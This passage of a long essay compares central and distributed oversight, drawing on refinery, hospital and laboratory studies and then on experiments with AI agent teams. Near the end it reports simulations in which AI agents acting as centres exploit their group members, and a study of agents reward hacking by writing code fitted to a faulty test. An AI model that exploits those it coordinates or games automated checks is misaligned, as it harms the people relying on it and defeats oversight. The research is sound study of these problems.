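Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, also found a relationship between a refinery's financial resources and its accidental releases, using a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. The result was significant at p = 0.01, so chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in a hundred, but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. For example, a refinery that is short of money might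 keep fewer spare parts and fewer people on shift, so a disturbance would spread before anyone could contain it. If he is right, an organisation can reduce some of its tight coupling by spending more.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 refineries in those years, controlled for complexity and coupling and found that available resources were related to staff injury rates too. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment had no significant relationship with either releases or injuries. This is only weak evidence that such spending is useless, because a refinery may spend heavily on safety after a fire, which would make spending look harmful and could hide a real benefit.

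The results on complexity and coupling bear on Perrow's explanation of accidents, and the results on resources bear mainly on how much slack a plant can afford. Neither set bears on his dilemma about central and local control, because a refinery whose operators could shut down a unit on their own would get the same scores as one whose operators had to phone a manager first.

### Does complexity make a system harder to understand?

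In Perrow's theory, complexity is dangerous largely because people cannot understand what is happening. Wolf measured complexity and accidents but not understanding. Sammarco's experiment with a simulated lighting controller did measure understanding, or at least people's opinion of it.

The controller keeps an office at a steady brightness as the sunlight changes, and switches to another setting when the room has been empty for a while. Each volunteer carried out three sets of tasks on a more complex version and a simpler one, and half of them started with the complex version. After each set they rated the system from 1 to 5 on questions such as how easy it was to anticipate its behaviour. Observers who did not know the purpose of the research took notes, which also counted towards the scores. The median scores for the three sets of tasks fell in these ranges:

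| | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability (anticipating what it will do) | 2.4–2.6 | 4.4–5.0 |
| Observability (seeing what state it is in) | 3.8–4.1 | 4.4–5.0 |
| Usability | 3.8–4.0 | 4.3–4.7 |

Complexity lowered predictability by about two points and observability by less than one. People could still see fairly well what the lights were doing, but they had much more trouble telling what would happen next. If AI agents are similar, simplifying their permissions will help their overseers more than improving the dashboard.

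Sammarco then checked which features of the design correlated with poor ratings. Of his fifteen measures, a count of independent paths through the system's requirements had the strongest correlation, at 0.54. The other four that passed his threshold had correlations of about 0.3. The fifteen measures covered only three of the thirteen features that Perrow lists, and none of the three concerns tight coupling, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people understand a system when they have little time.

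The ratings can also mislead, because someone who is confidently wrong about a system will call it predictable, as the operators at Three Mile Island might have done in the first minutes of the accident. Sammarco dropped four of the 32 volunteers because they gave almost nothing but top marks while the observers' notes suggested much lower ones. Dropping them was reasonable, but it probably makes the difference between the versions look a little larger. Most of the volunteers had technical jobs, which he thinks made them harder to confuse than other people.

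A stricter test would be to have people predict what the system will do and count how often they are right. The company could do this with little effort before letting an agent work unattended. It could describe twenty situations to the team, have each member write down what the agent will do in each, and then run the agent through them on a copy of the database.

### Nursing units

Hospitals provide much larger samples than refineries, and many have tried to copy the habits of high-reliability organisations. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, turned the five high-reliability principles into nine survey questions, such as whether colleagues talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them. They received answers from 1,685 nurses, about half of those they asked, in 125 units of 13 American Catholic hospitals. For the 94 units that supplied figures, they compared each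 unit's average score with the medication errors and patient falls it reported in the next six months.

After allowing for staffing, nurses' education and several other factors, units that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale reported 49% fewer medication errors and 47% fewer falls. But few units differ by a whole point. In a follow-up paper, the standard deviation between units was 0.35 points, and a difference of that size would correspond to about 21% fewer errors and 20% fewer falls.

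The follow-up, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), covers 1,033 nurses in 78 units, apparently from the same survey. Its estimate is smaller, at 29% fewer reported errors per point, or about 11% fewer for a difference of 0.35. One likely reason is that it adjusted for the number of beds, which the first analysis did not. Bigger units had lower scores and, because they treated more patients, more errors to report.

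These figures are counts of reports. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier research in which reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 15% of them, while another makes 200 and reports 5%. The first unit files 15 reports and the second files 10, so the second looks safer even though it made twice as many errors.

The follow-up shows signs of this problem. With the other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the unit's manager was associated with about 22% more reported errors. Nurses who trust their manager are probably more willing to admit mistakes, since trusted managers seem unlikely to cause them.

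If the nine habits also encourage reporting, their true benefit could be larger than measured, because more reporting would partly hide a fall in errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe also report that managers gave lower safety ratings to units with more reported errors, which suggests the reports reflect real trouble. But the managers could presumably see the reports, so their ratings are not independent evidence. Nurses who talk over their mistakes with each other may also feel less need to file a form. To settle this, researchers would have to watch nurses give out medicines and count the errors themselves.

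The most interesting result for oversight design concerns care pathways, which are standard plans for treating particular conditions. Pathways alone had no clear relationship with reported errors. But among units with high scores for safety habits, those that used pathways extensively reported about three fewer errors over six months than those that did not. The average unit reported twelve in that time. This fits the idea that central standards and local initiative work better together, but it is only a correlation, and the study measured pathway use with a single question to each unit's manager.

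### Programmes meant to make hospitals more reliable

A hospital where nurses already have good habits may be safe for other reasons, so studies of hospitals that set out to adopt those habits are more informative. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched three databases for research published since 2016. Of 3,305 records, only eleven studies met their criteria. They conclude that high-reliability programmes are associated with better patient safety, but they did not assess the quality of the studies, and the evidence on serious harm is mixed.

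The most encouraging study followed 32 children's hospitals for three years from 2012. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much would have changed anyway. A second study covered 25 children's hospitals and found that those further along towards high reliability did not have significantly less serious harm. Hospitals that scored higher on safety culture, one part of the reliability measure, did have less harm.

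The Truman VA Medical Center, a veterans' hospital in Missouri, ran a three-year programme from 2016. Reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm fell from 104 to 42. Events that did cause serious harm showed no significant change. Morales and colleagues count this hospital among those where serious events fell, but their table shows a fall only in the near misses. Staff may have become more willing to report events while the dangers diminished, or they may have started to classify events differently.

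The best comparison comes from the rest of the American veterans' health system. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) used data from 139 facilities, of which 18 began the programme in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021. The first group reported more events and more close calls. According to Morales and colleagues' review, its adverse events also rose slightly while those elsewhere fell, and serious events did not differ significantly. Morales and colleagues attribute the rise to better detection, which is plausible, but the same explanation could be given if the programme had failed. The other facilities also joined the programme before the study ended, so they became a weaker comparison each year.

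Serious events are so rare that small studies have little chance of detecting an improvement. Suppose researchers compare two groups of hospitals whose true rates are 0.77 and 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days, the difference seen in the children's hospitals. If events are independent, the researchers need about 1.6 million patient-days in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A full 200-bed hospital would take 22 years to reach that total. The finding of no change at a single hospital is therefore very weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

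Injuries to staff are more common, but the programme made no visible difference to them either. In an earlier study of 124 veterans' facilities, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), neither the length of the programme nor staff opinions of it predicted how often employees hurt themselves while lifting or moving patients. Facilities with more staff per patient had fewer such injuries, but this relationship disappeared after adjusting for facility size and complexity. The study could have missed a reduction smaller than about 13%. Lifting injuries are also a poor test of habits designed for catching surprises, since staff already know that lifting a heavy patient is risky.

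### Who decides?

Few of these studies measured who had authority, so they are more useful for testing the causes of accidents than for comparing hierarchical with distributed oversight. The nursing survey comes closest, with two questions on deference to expertise. The first is whether nurses use their colleagues' unique skills when solving a problem, and the second is whether they quickly pool their expertise in a crisis. A unit could get the top score on both even if a senior doctor made every decision. Neither question covers whether nurses may halt a procedure or what happens to those who do.

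The programmes also don't isolate the effect of distributing authority. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* lists the Truman hospital's changes, including daily walk-arounds by leaders, annual surveys, team training, a yearly review of standard processes, and improvement projects in each unit. Some of these may encourage junior staff to speak up, but none explicitly gives them a new right to decide or stop anything. Even if the programme had halved serious harm, we wouldn't know whether distributing authority had helped.

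A direct test would have to record who may stop the work, how often they do so and how often a superior overrules them. It would also need a count of errors that doesn't depend on the same people's reports. The company could run such a test more easily than a hospital could, because its agents' actions leave logs. It could choose ten of its twenty teams at random and let their members halt agents freely, while members of the other ten had to ask the safety office first. It could then plant harmless faults, such as duplicate invoices in a test account, and count for itself how many each group caught.

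A few months of this could show which rule is better for everyday mistakes. It would show much less about a flaw in the language model all the agents share, because such a flaw might appear only once in several years and then affect both groups of teams on the same day.

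## Laboratory experiments with human teams

Psychologists have run controlled experiments comparing centralized and distributed groups since the late 1940s, mostly with students. Because the experimenter assigns each group its arrangement, differences in results are better evidence of cause than differences between refineries or hospitals. But the groups have usually been small, the sessions short, and the rules of the task known to everyone.

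### The wheel and the circle

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Alex Bavelas devised a mathematical way to describe who can communicate with whom in a group. His colleague Harold Leavitt then tested whether the pattern matters. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), Leavitt describes seating five students around a table with partitions between them. Each had a card showing five symbols out of a set of six, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The students had to find it by passing written notes through slots.

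Leavitt controlled who could write to whom by blocking some of the slots. In the circle, each student could write to two neighbours. In the wheel, four students could write only to the fifth, who sat at the hub. He also tested two patterns in between. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved fifteen problems in about fifty minutes.

The wheel was faster than the circle, even though it needs more rounds of notes. Members of the circle could all learn the answer in three rounds of simultaneous notes. The wheel needs five rounds, one for the outer members to write to the hub and four for the hub to write back to each of them.

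| Average per group | Circle | Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution | 50.4 seconds | 32.0 seconds |
| Fewest notes in a correct solution | 19.6 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their own job (0–100) | 65.6 | 46.7 |

The wheel groups found a routine by the fourth or fifth problem and kept to it. The circle groups never found one, and most of their members just sent notes until they could work out an answer. Solution times varied so much that Leavitt compared only the fastest times.

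The wheel depended heavily on the person at the hub. In one group, that person mistook incoming notes about symbols for finished answers and passed them on to everybody. Over all fifteen problems, one wheel group made 34 of the five wheel groups' 49 errors. The circle groups made more errors in total but corrected 61% of them, a higher share than in any other pattern.

Central control may also have made it harder for a good idea to spread. There were only six symbols, so a student could save time by sending the one missing from the card instead of the five on it. Somebody used this trick in two circle groups and four wheel groups. Everyone adopted it in both circle groups but in only one of the wheel groups, and at least one wheel member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. Leavitt calls this suggestive, as the numbers are tiny.

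The wheel worked well for collecting facts that somebody already had, a task that was only mildly opaque. Each student saw one of the five cards and did not know the whole network, but everyone knew the rules, and eight notes were enough to give all five the answer.

### Harder problems and longer practice

The wheel's advantage disappeared when the problems became harder. *Communications and Group Decision-Making* (Hiltz, 1975) reviews the many experiments that followed Leavitt's. In one type of problem, a company is moving office and the group must work out how many trucks it needs. Different members know that there are 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters, and that a truck holds 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters. To reach the answer, seven, somebody has to work out which facts matter and then do the sums.

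In 1964, Marvin Shaw, who introduced problems like these, counted the results of eighteen experiments. Each number below is a count of comparisons between a centralised network, such as the wheel, and a decentralised one, such as the circle.

| | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised faster | 14 | 0 |
| Decentralised faster | 4 | 18 |
| Centralised made more errors | 0 | 6 |
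| Decentralised made more errors | 9 | 1 |
| No difference in errors | 1 | 3 |

The usual explanation is saturation. The person at the hub of a wheel has to read every note, answer questions and solve the problem, which is too much to handle alone when the problem is hard. Hubbard and colleagues modelled the same overload in a headquarters. The pattern in speed is striking, but it comes from a count, which gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. The "complex" problems were also only modestly complex, since the facts on the cards led to one right answer and nothing interacted in unexpected ways.

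Other experiments suggest that a communication network affects a group mainly by making it easier or harder for the group to organise itself. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon tested this idea in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*. According to Hiltz, circle groups and groups in which everyone could write to everyone had more trouble organising themselves than wheel groups. But once they had formed a hierarchy of their own, with two or three levels, their three fastest solutions took about as long as those of the wheel groups.

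Practice can remove the performance difference between wheel and circle groups. In 1969 Robert Burgess gave four-person groups simple problems until their speed stopped improving, which took about 500 problems. Earlier experimenters had stopped at 60 or fewer. He also rewarded speed and punished errors with a loud buzzer and a control board that locked for fifteen seconds. By the end, the two kinds of group performed equally well. Shane, in *A Simulation Study of One and Two Level Hierarchical Communication Networks*, also suspects that short sessions explain some of the contradictory findings in this field.

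A leader's behaviour may matter more than the structure of the communication network. In an experiment by Snadowsky, which Hiltz also reviews, some leaders had instructions to give orders and others to encourage discussion. Once the groups were organised, complex problems took about 2.4 minutes under leaders who encouraged discussion and 3.2 minutes under those who gave orders, whether the network was a wheel or open to all. So the company could give its twenty teams an open channel and still get slow decisions if the head of the safety office used it only to give orders.

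### Fighting simulated fires

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer used simulated forest fires to study decisions about systems that change by themselves. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* describes one simulation, NEWFIRE, in which the player is a fire chief looking at a map of 324 squares. Burning squares turn red, and the fire spreads with the wind. The player can send out up to eight fire-fighting units, which need time to travel, get ready and put the fire out. If the player sends only enough units for the fire's current size, the fire may be too big for them by the time they arrive.

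In earlier studies with NEWFIRE, players soon learned to respond quickly and with many units. They had much more trouble when a unit waited before obeying an order, or when its reports arrived late. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people can watch a unit travel across the map, but have to infer a hidden delay from its effects. A player who sees no response may send more units to a fire that is already under control, and one who receives a late report may trust it even though the fire has since grown.

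Late reports would also be a serious problem for the company. If each of its 1,000 agents takes 100 actions an hour and the logs arrive five minutes late, the safety office is always about 8,300 actions behind. If the dashboard showed the age of each reading, the staff would at least not have to infer the delay.

Brehmer and Nählinder then tested how well players had learned to allow for travel time. Ten students fought fires that needed either one unit or four. They sent an average of 4.2 units to the large fires and 3.2 to the small ones, far more than the small fires needed. They also moved most of their units to new positions before any fire had started. In a second experiment, forty students had to leave their units in place until a fire started, and they did not distinguish between the two sizes of fire. Players did better when they could move units beforehand. The students apparently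 relied on good positions instead of understanding how the fire and the units would behave.

NEWFIRE was opaque mainly because players were poor at predicting where a fire would go, even though they saw each fire immediately and accurately. When reports were delayed, they also lost track of what their own units were doing. These experiments test one person with a full map and complete authority, so they show a weakness that a central controller can have, but not whether a group would cope better.

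When several people fight a simulated fire together, each typically commands some of the units and sees part of the map. Post, Rasker and Schraagen (1997), in *The role of communication and coordination in team decision making*, studied a team version of this task at TNO, a Dutch research institute. Fires broke out in inhabited buildings in the simulated city, and the team had to save as many people as possible with limited resources. The team did best when it observed the situation and allocated resources at the same time.

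In one comparison, teams that could exchange only data, such as the facts about a fire, performed worse than teams that could talk freely. The restricted teams could still pass on everything the task required. Teams also performed better when knowledge about the task was spread across their members. Teams that could talk freely exchanged a lot of this knowledge, both during and between fires.

Post and colleagues describe a real accident in which a Belgian military transport plane crashed at a Dutch airport with a brass band of 37 people in the back. The air traffic controller knew there were passengers, but the emergency services either never got the message or misunderstood it, so they sent too few resources and concentrated on the cockpit. If the controller and the rescuers had talked freely, the controller would have heard where they were searching and might have noticed the mistake.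 Similarly, the company's teams need a way to tell each other what they are about to do, as well as shared logs.

### A network that felt more confusing

Military writers often expect a network to give everyone a better grasp of the situation. *Hierarchy or Network in Military Command Organizations?* (Bakken, Haerem and Ruud, 2006) tested this in Norway with 79 participants from the army, navy and air force. The players formed a chain of command with strategic, operational and tactical levels, and dealt with crises such as ethnic violence or weapons smuggling. In three scenarios, messages had to follow the chain of command and nobody could talk aloud. In the other three, the staff encouraged all the players to communicate with each other.

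The participants rated their awareness of the situation higher under the hierarchy and found the tasks easier to analyse, the opposite of what Bakken and colleagues had predicted. In the network, the operational headquarters thought the operation had gone significantly better than the tactical units did. Bakken and colleagues suggest that tactical units in a network take on one another's problems, which makes their work more uncertain and the headquarters' work less so.

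This crisis game was the most opaque task described so far, because an action that calmed the crisis at first could make it worse later through rules the players could not see. But the ratings measure only how well people thought they understood it. A unit that hears only from its own headquarters may feel well informed because it never learns about trouble elsewhere, while a unit in a network hears about that trouble and may become less confident for good reason. To tell which group understood more, the researchers would have needed to ask factual questions, such as where the other units were, and score the answers.

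### Changing the structure

The carrier crews in the Berkeley studies switched between three patterns of authority as their work changed. Researchers at Michigan State University have tested how well newly formed teams can make such switches.

*The Influence of Training and Structure Transitioning on Command and Control Team* (Ilgen and Hollenbeck, 2002) describes experiments with a simulation in which four people defend an area of airspace using several kinds of vehicle. It reports that novices could learn the simulation in an hour to an hour and a half. The players knew what their vehicles could do, so the simulation was opaque mainly because they might not know where the next aircraft would come from.

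One early experiment varied how 80 teams divided their work. Functional teams, in which each person specialised in one kind of task, did better when aircraft came from a predictable direction. Divisional teams, in which each person had one vehicle of every kind and could work more independently, did better when aircraft could come from any direction. The divisional teams' performance also depended on members' cognitive ability, because each person had a more complicated job. Giving the company's teams full responsibility for their own agents might likewise require more capable people than giving each team one narrow check.

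In a second experiment, 66 teams changed from one structure to the other. Teams that moved from functional to divisional work performed better after the change than teams that moved the opposite way. Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues, in *Asymmetric adaptability*, attribute the difference to coordination. Specialists have to talk to each other, and the habit does no harm when they become more independent. People who start out independent haven't developed that habit when they become specialists.

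Hollenbeck and colleagues changed who held authority, which neither earlier experiment did, in *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* (2011), a study of 93 four-person teams in a command simulation. Some teams moved from central to local decision making and others from local to central. The move to central decision making was harder. Those teams became less adaptable, as one would expect under central control, but did not gain the efficiency it is supposed to bring.

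*Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962), a study of note-passing groups, also found that a group's earlier network affected how efficiently it worked in a later one. An experiment that tests each structure on new groups can therefore mislead about what will happen when an existing organisation reorganises.

This is awkward for organisations that leave decisions to local teams in normal times and plan to centralise in an emergency. If the safety office took over decisions from twenty independent teams, it might slow them down without coordinating them. The carriers switched in both directions, but their crews had months of training, stable ranks and rehearsed emergency roles. The laboratory teams had none of these, so their difficulty may partly reflect a lack of practice. The company should at least rehearse the move to central control, with the office taking over exactly the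 decisions it would take over in an emergency.

Teams can also adjust without reorganising. Ilgen and Hollenbeck describe an experiment with 62 teams in which members could take over work from an overloaded colleague. Emotionally stable members gave much more of this help than anxious ones. Such help works only if members understand each other's jobs, but it doesn't require them to learn a new structure.

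### When several teams plan separately

The company's twenty teams form what psychologists call a multiteam system, in which teams with their own tasks depend on one another for the overall result. Fire, police and ambulance crews at a major accident are another example. Research on single teams had found that people perform better when they take part in planning. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, Lanaj and colleagues (2013) tested whether this also holds for multiteam systems. They studied 3,780 people in 210 systems, each made up of three specialised teams of six.

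Teams that made their own plans took more initiative and set themselves higher goals, both of which improved the performance of the whole system. But they also took excessive risks and failed to coordinate with one another, which harmed performance more than the initiative and higher goals helped it. Each team could understand its own job, but because each had its own specialism, nobody could see from one team's work how all the plans would fit together.

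The result resembles the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case, where separate groups made decisions that combined badly, but the experiment is stronger evidence because it includes many systems and compares different ways of planning. Both kinds of loss might be smaller if the teams made their own plans and someone checked how the plans interacted and how much risk they involved in total, so it doesn't follow that the centre should write every plan. In the company, a team could plan its own invoice work, but would need another team's agreement for a plan that uses that team's database.

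Matusik, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) found that when standalone teams became part of a multiteam system, many different team properties suffered. A company that links its teams to improve oversight may therefore weaken the teams that do the overseeing, at least for a while.

### Small groups, short sessions and known rules

The network experiments that Hiltz reviews compared groups of three, four and five people. Five people form only ten pairs, so everyone can talk to everyone, but twenty teams form 190 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Hiltz guessed that in a group of fifteen or twenty, two connected hubs would handle complex problems better than a network open to all. The circle network's better results on hard problems are therefore poor evidence that a large organisation can work without a centre. They are also no evidence that one office could handle everything, because the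 hub's burden grows with the size of the group.

Burgess's groups needed about 500 problems to reach their best speed, so a fifty-minute session mostly measures how fast strangers get organised. The results are a poor guide to a company's routine work, which staff repeat for years, but may be a better guide to a new kind of incident, when people from several teams have to work together for the first time.

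The most serious limitation of these experiments is that the systems had known rules. In nearly all the tasks, a participant who had all the facts could have worked out a good answer, and the experimenter always knew how the system worked. Bakken and colleagues hid some of the rules, but they measured only opinions. None of the experiments shows whether central or distributed teams are better at noticing that a system no longer works the way they think it does, as the operators at Three Mile Island needed to do.

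Researchers could test this by having teams run a simulated plant, secretly changing one of its rules halfway through, and recording how long each kind of team takes to notice and how much damage it does in the meantime. To compare experienced teams with new ones, they would need to give some teams hundreds of trials before the change. Few volunteers would complete that many, so researchers could use AI agents instead.

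## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can run experiments on oversight with AI agents that they could not run in a refinery or a hospital. They can change who may talk to whom, or who checks whose work, while keeping the model, the tools and the task the same, and they can repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

These experiments provide evidence about how a team's structure affects its work and how mistakes and cheating spread through the team. They do not test whether people can oversee AI agents, because other programs coordinate and check the agents. The overseer usually runs on the same model as the agents it oversees.

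### Where an orchestrator helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents, which work separately until a last step joins their results
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back
- a decentralised team, whose members debate in rounds until they agree
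- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents

Most teams had three working agents. The first version of the study, in December 2025, covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of task, which makes 9 × 5 × 4 = 180 configurations. Every configuration had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent had to itself. A later version added two kinds of task and brought the total to 260. These are average success rates for five of the six kinds:

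| | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

An orchestrator helped most with financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on operations. Crafting can't be divided this way because each step changes the materials available for the next. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages about steps that were barely necessary.

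On average, centralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and decentralised teams took almost as many as centralised ones. Hybrids took six times as many turns as a single agent and did no better. In Shaw's count of experiments with people, decentralised groups were faster on every complex problem. The agents show no such pattern. Their overall success rates were 46% for centralised teams and 48% for decentralised ones.

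The best-supported finding is that a team adds little once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The main tests included no models newer than GPT-5's generation, and newer agents will exceed that rate on many more tasks. A company might still want an orchestrator as a safeguard. In software repair, the orchestrator lowered success by less than two percentage points. That would be a small loss if the orchestrator also stopped dangerous actions, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

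They also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same family on web research. In all three families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by two to five points. With only 100 questions per test, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The result is mildly encouraging for overseers who are less capable than the systems they oversee, but the orchestrator had to get an answer, not to catch a worker hiding something.

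Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that picks the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back. It did worse on three newer models, wrongly predicting for each that the hybrid would do best at web research. A company that wants to know whether its own agents need an orchestrator should probably test them with and without one.

### What the error figures measure

The study is also often quoted for its "error amplification" figures, which are 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, explains error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) quotes both figures as ratios of error rates, but warns against putting them into the paper's own formulas.

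In the newest version of their paper, Kim and colleagues explain that the figures come from the agents' traces, which are logs of their work, and measure extra computation. They put the ratio of wrong answers at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The failure rates also show that the figures can't be ratios of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. The independent agents failed on 63%, or 1.2 times as often, and the centralised teams failed on 54%, about the same as a single agent. The newest version still describes individual mistakes as cascading to the final output, so readers will probably keep mistaking the figures for ratios of wrong answers.

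The independent agents also didn't check each other's work, and the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Sah and Stiglitz's committees, by contrast, work because somebody counts the approvals. The agents' poor results are a reason to check work, but they aren't evidence against independent checkers.

A breakdown by type of error is more useful. The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% among independent agents, 11.5% in decentralised teams and 9.1% in centralised ones. The rates of lost context, such as forgetting a fact established earlier, were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. So an orchestrator caught somewhat more errors than peers did, but most of the improvement came from having any check at all.

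### Fifteen settings between two extremes

Most real organisations mix central and decentralised control. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested fifteen settings on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same model and the same five agents throughout. At 0, a controller takes the whole problem, plans the work, picks workers and reviews their results. At 1, the problem goes to an agent that can solve it, split it or forward it to another agent. At every setting in between, a coordinator breaks the problem into pieces and sends each piece at random to the central branch or the decentralised one. The pieces are small up to 0.5 and larger above it. Within each half of the scale, the decentralised branch's share rises from almost none of the pieces to all or nearly all of them.

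An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six comparisons. This is weak evidence for mixtures, because thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate. If all fifteen were equally good, an intermediate setting would still be expected to come first by chance in about five of the six.

Most of the winners also did very little mixing:

| Test questions | Wholly central | Best intermediate setting | Its decentralised share | Wholly decentralised |
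|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62% | 67% | 20% | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro, agents trained on other questions | 66% | 86% | 100% | 84% |
| MMLU-Pro, agents trained on similar questions | 71% | 85% | 50% or almost 0% (a tie) | 64% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level problems) | 56% | 73% | almost 0% | 55% |
| SMFR (reasoning) | 24% | 41% | almost 0% | 4% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 22% | 89% | almost 100% | 95% |

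Peng and colleagues warn that mixing may not have caused the gains, and suggest that breaking up the problem contributed. The BBH results make this quite plausible. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 raised accuracy from 22% to 75%, even though almost every piece still went to the central branch. The main change was that a coordinator divided the problem first and combined the answers afterwards.

That coordinator is a central planner, and it operated in every intermediate setting, including those where the decentralised branch did everything else. How the work was divided seems to have mattered more than which branch did it. Small pieces also gave more consistent results from run to run than large ones in all six comparisons, though this is weak evidence because each setting had only two or three runs. This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that the company with 1,000 AI agents should give them narrow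 jobs.

### Agents that choose their own centres

In both of those studies the researchers decided who was in charge, but in *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) let the agents decide. They were interested in polycentric governance, in which several formally independent centres of authority coexist and adjust to one another.

In their game, each group has one centre that makes decisions for the other members. The group loses a fixed 1 per round, split equally among everyone in it. Members other than the centre also lose 0.6 per round by giving up control. An agent on its own loses 1. A member other than the centre loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in a group of two and 0.33 + 0.6 = 0.93 in a group of three, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

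The centre can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it in each of the five rounds before anyone may leave. If that member then leaves for good, the remaining agents have to share the cost among fewer. In a group of *m*, the centre's own cost per round rises by

1/(m − 1) − 1/m = 1/(m(m − 1))

After each round the game continues with a probability of 99%. The centre gains about 1.96 by exploiting its members for five rounds, and the expected number of rounds after those five is about 95. In a group of seven, losing a member over that time costs the centre 95 ÷ 42 = 2.26, which is more than it gains from exploitation. In a group of eight the loss is only 95 ÷ 56 = 1.70, so the centre benefits from exploiting. Everyone gives up less in a bigger group, but the centre also loses less when a member leaves. To keep every group between three and seven, thirty agents need between five and ten centres.

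Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran five pairs of simulations, with 30 agents in each simulation. The agents used GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group of all 30. In the other, every agent began alone, and one volunteer became a centre that the rest could join. Both simulations then followed the same rules. Every five rounds, agents could found groups, leave them or stop being a centre, and exploited members always left at the next opportunity. Each simulation had twenty of these five-round periods.

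| | Began with one centre | Began with none |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploitation of members after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means the other members, taken together, would have been better off alone. Starting without a centre seems to have left them better off, but five pairs are too few to be sure.

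Several centres emerged in every simulation, and their groups never stabilised. Groups grew to as many as fourteen agents, centres exploited their members, and the groups shrank and formed again. Exploitation was also common in groups so small that the theory predicts none. In groups of three to seven, Luna began new exploitation in 21% of its decisions as a centre, compared with 28% in larger groups. One likely reason is that the theory assumes nobody replaces a member who leaves, whereas in the simulations centres could recruit new members and former members could often return.

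Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations Luna had faced. Both models volunteered to be centres more than 96% of the time, but Sol began new exploitation in 42% of its decisions, compared with 32% for Luna. In the cases where only Sol did so, it mostly wrote that others would replace the members who left, while Luna mostly emphasised the lasting harm of losing them. These explanations may not give the real reasons for the decisions. Sol never played a game of its own, so nobody knows how thirty Sol agents would behave together.

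The right to leave is therefore a weak check on an overseer that can easily replace whoever leaves. If the company set up several safety offices and let its teams choose among them, an office with a waiting list would have little reason to treat its teams well. Teams might also leave an office because it was strict, a problem that the game doesn't include. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, reputation or members leaving together could keep larger groups honest, but didn't test these.

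### A cheat in the shared record

Agents can also influence one another when none of them is in charge. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid wrote down each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked.

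Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code was bound to fail. The rules forbade code written to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna agents, and 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone.

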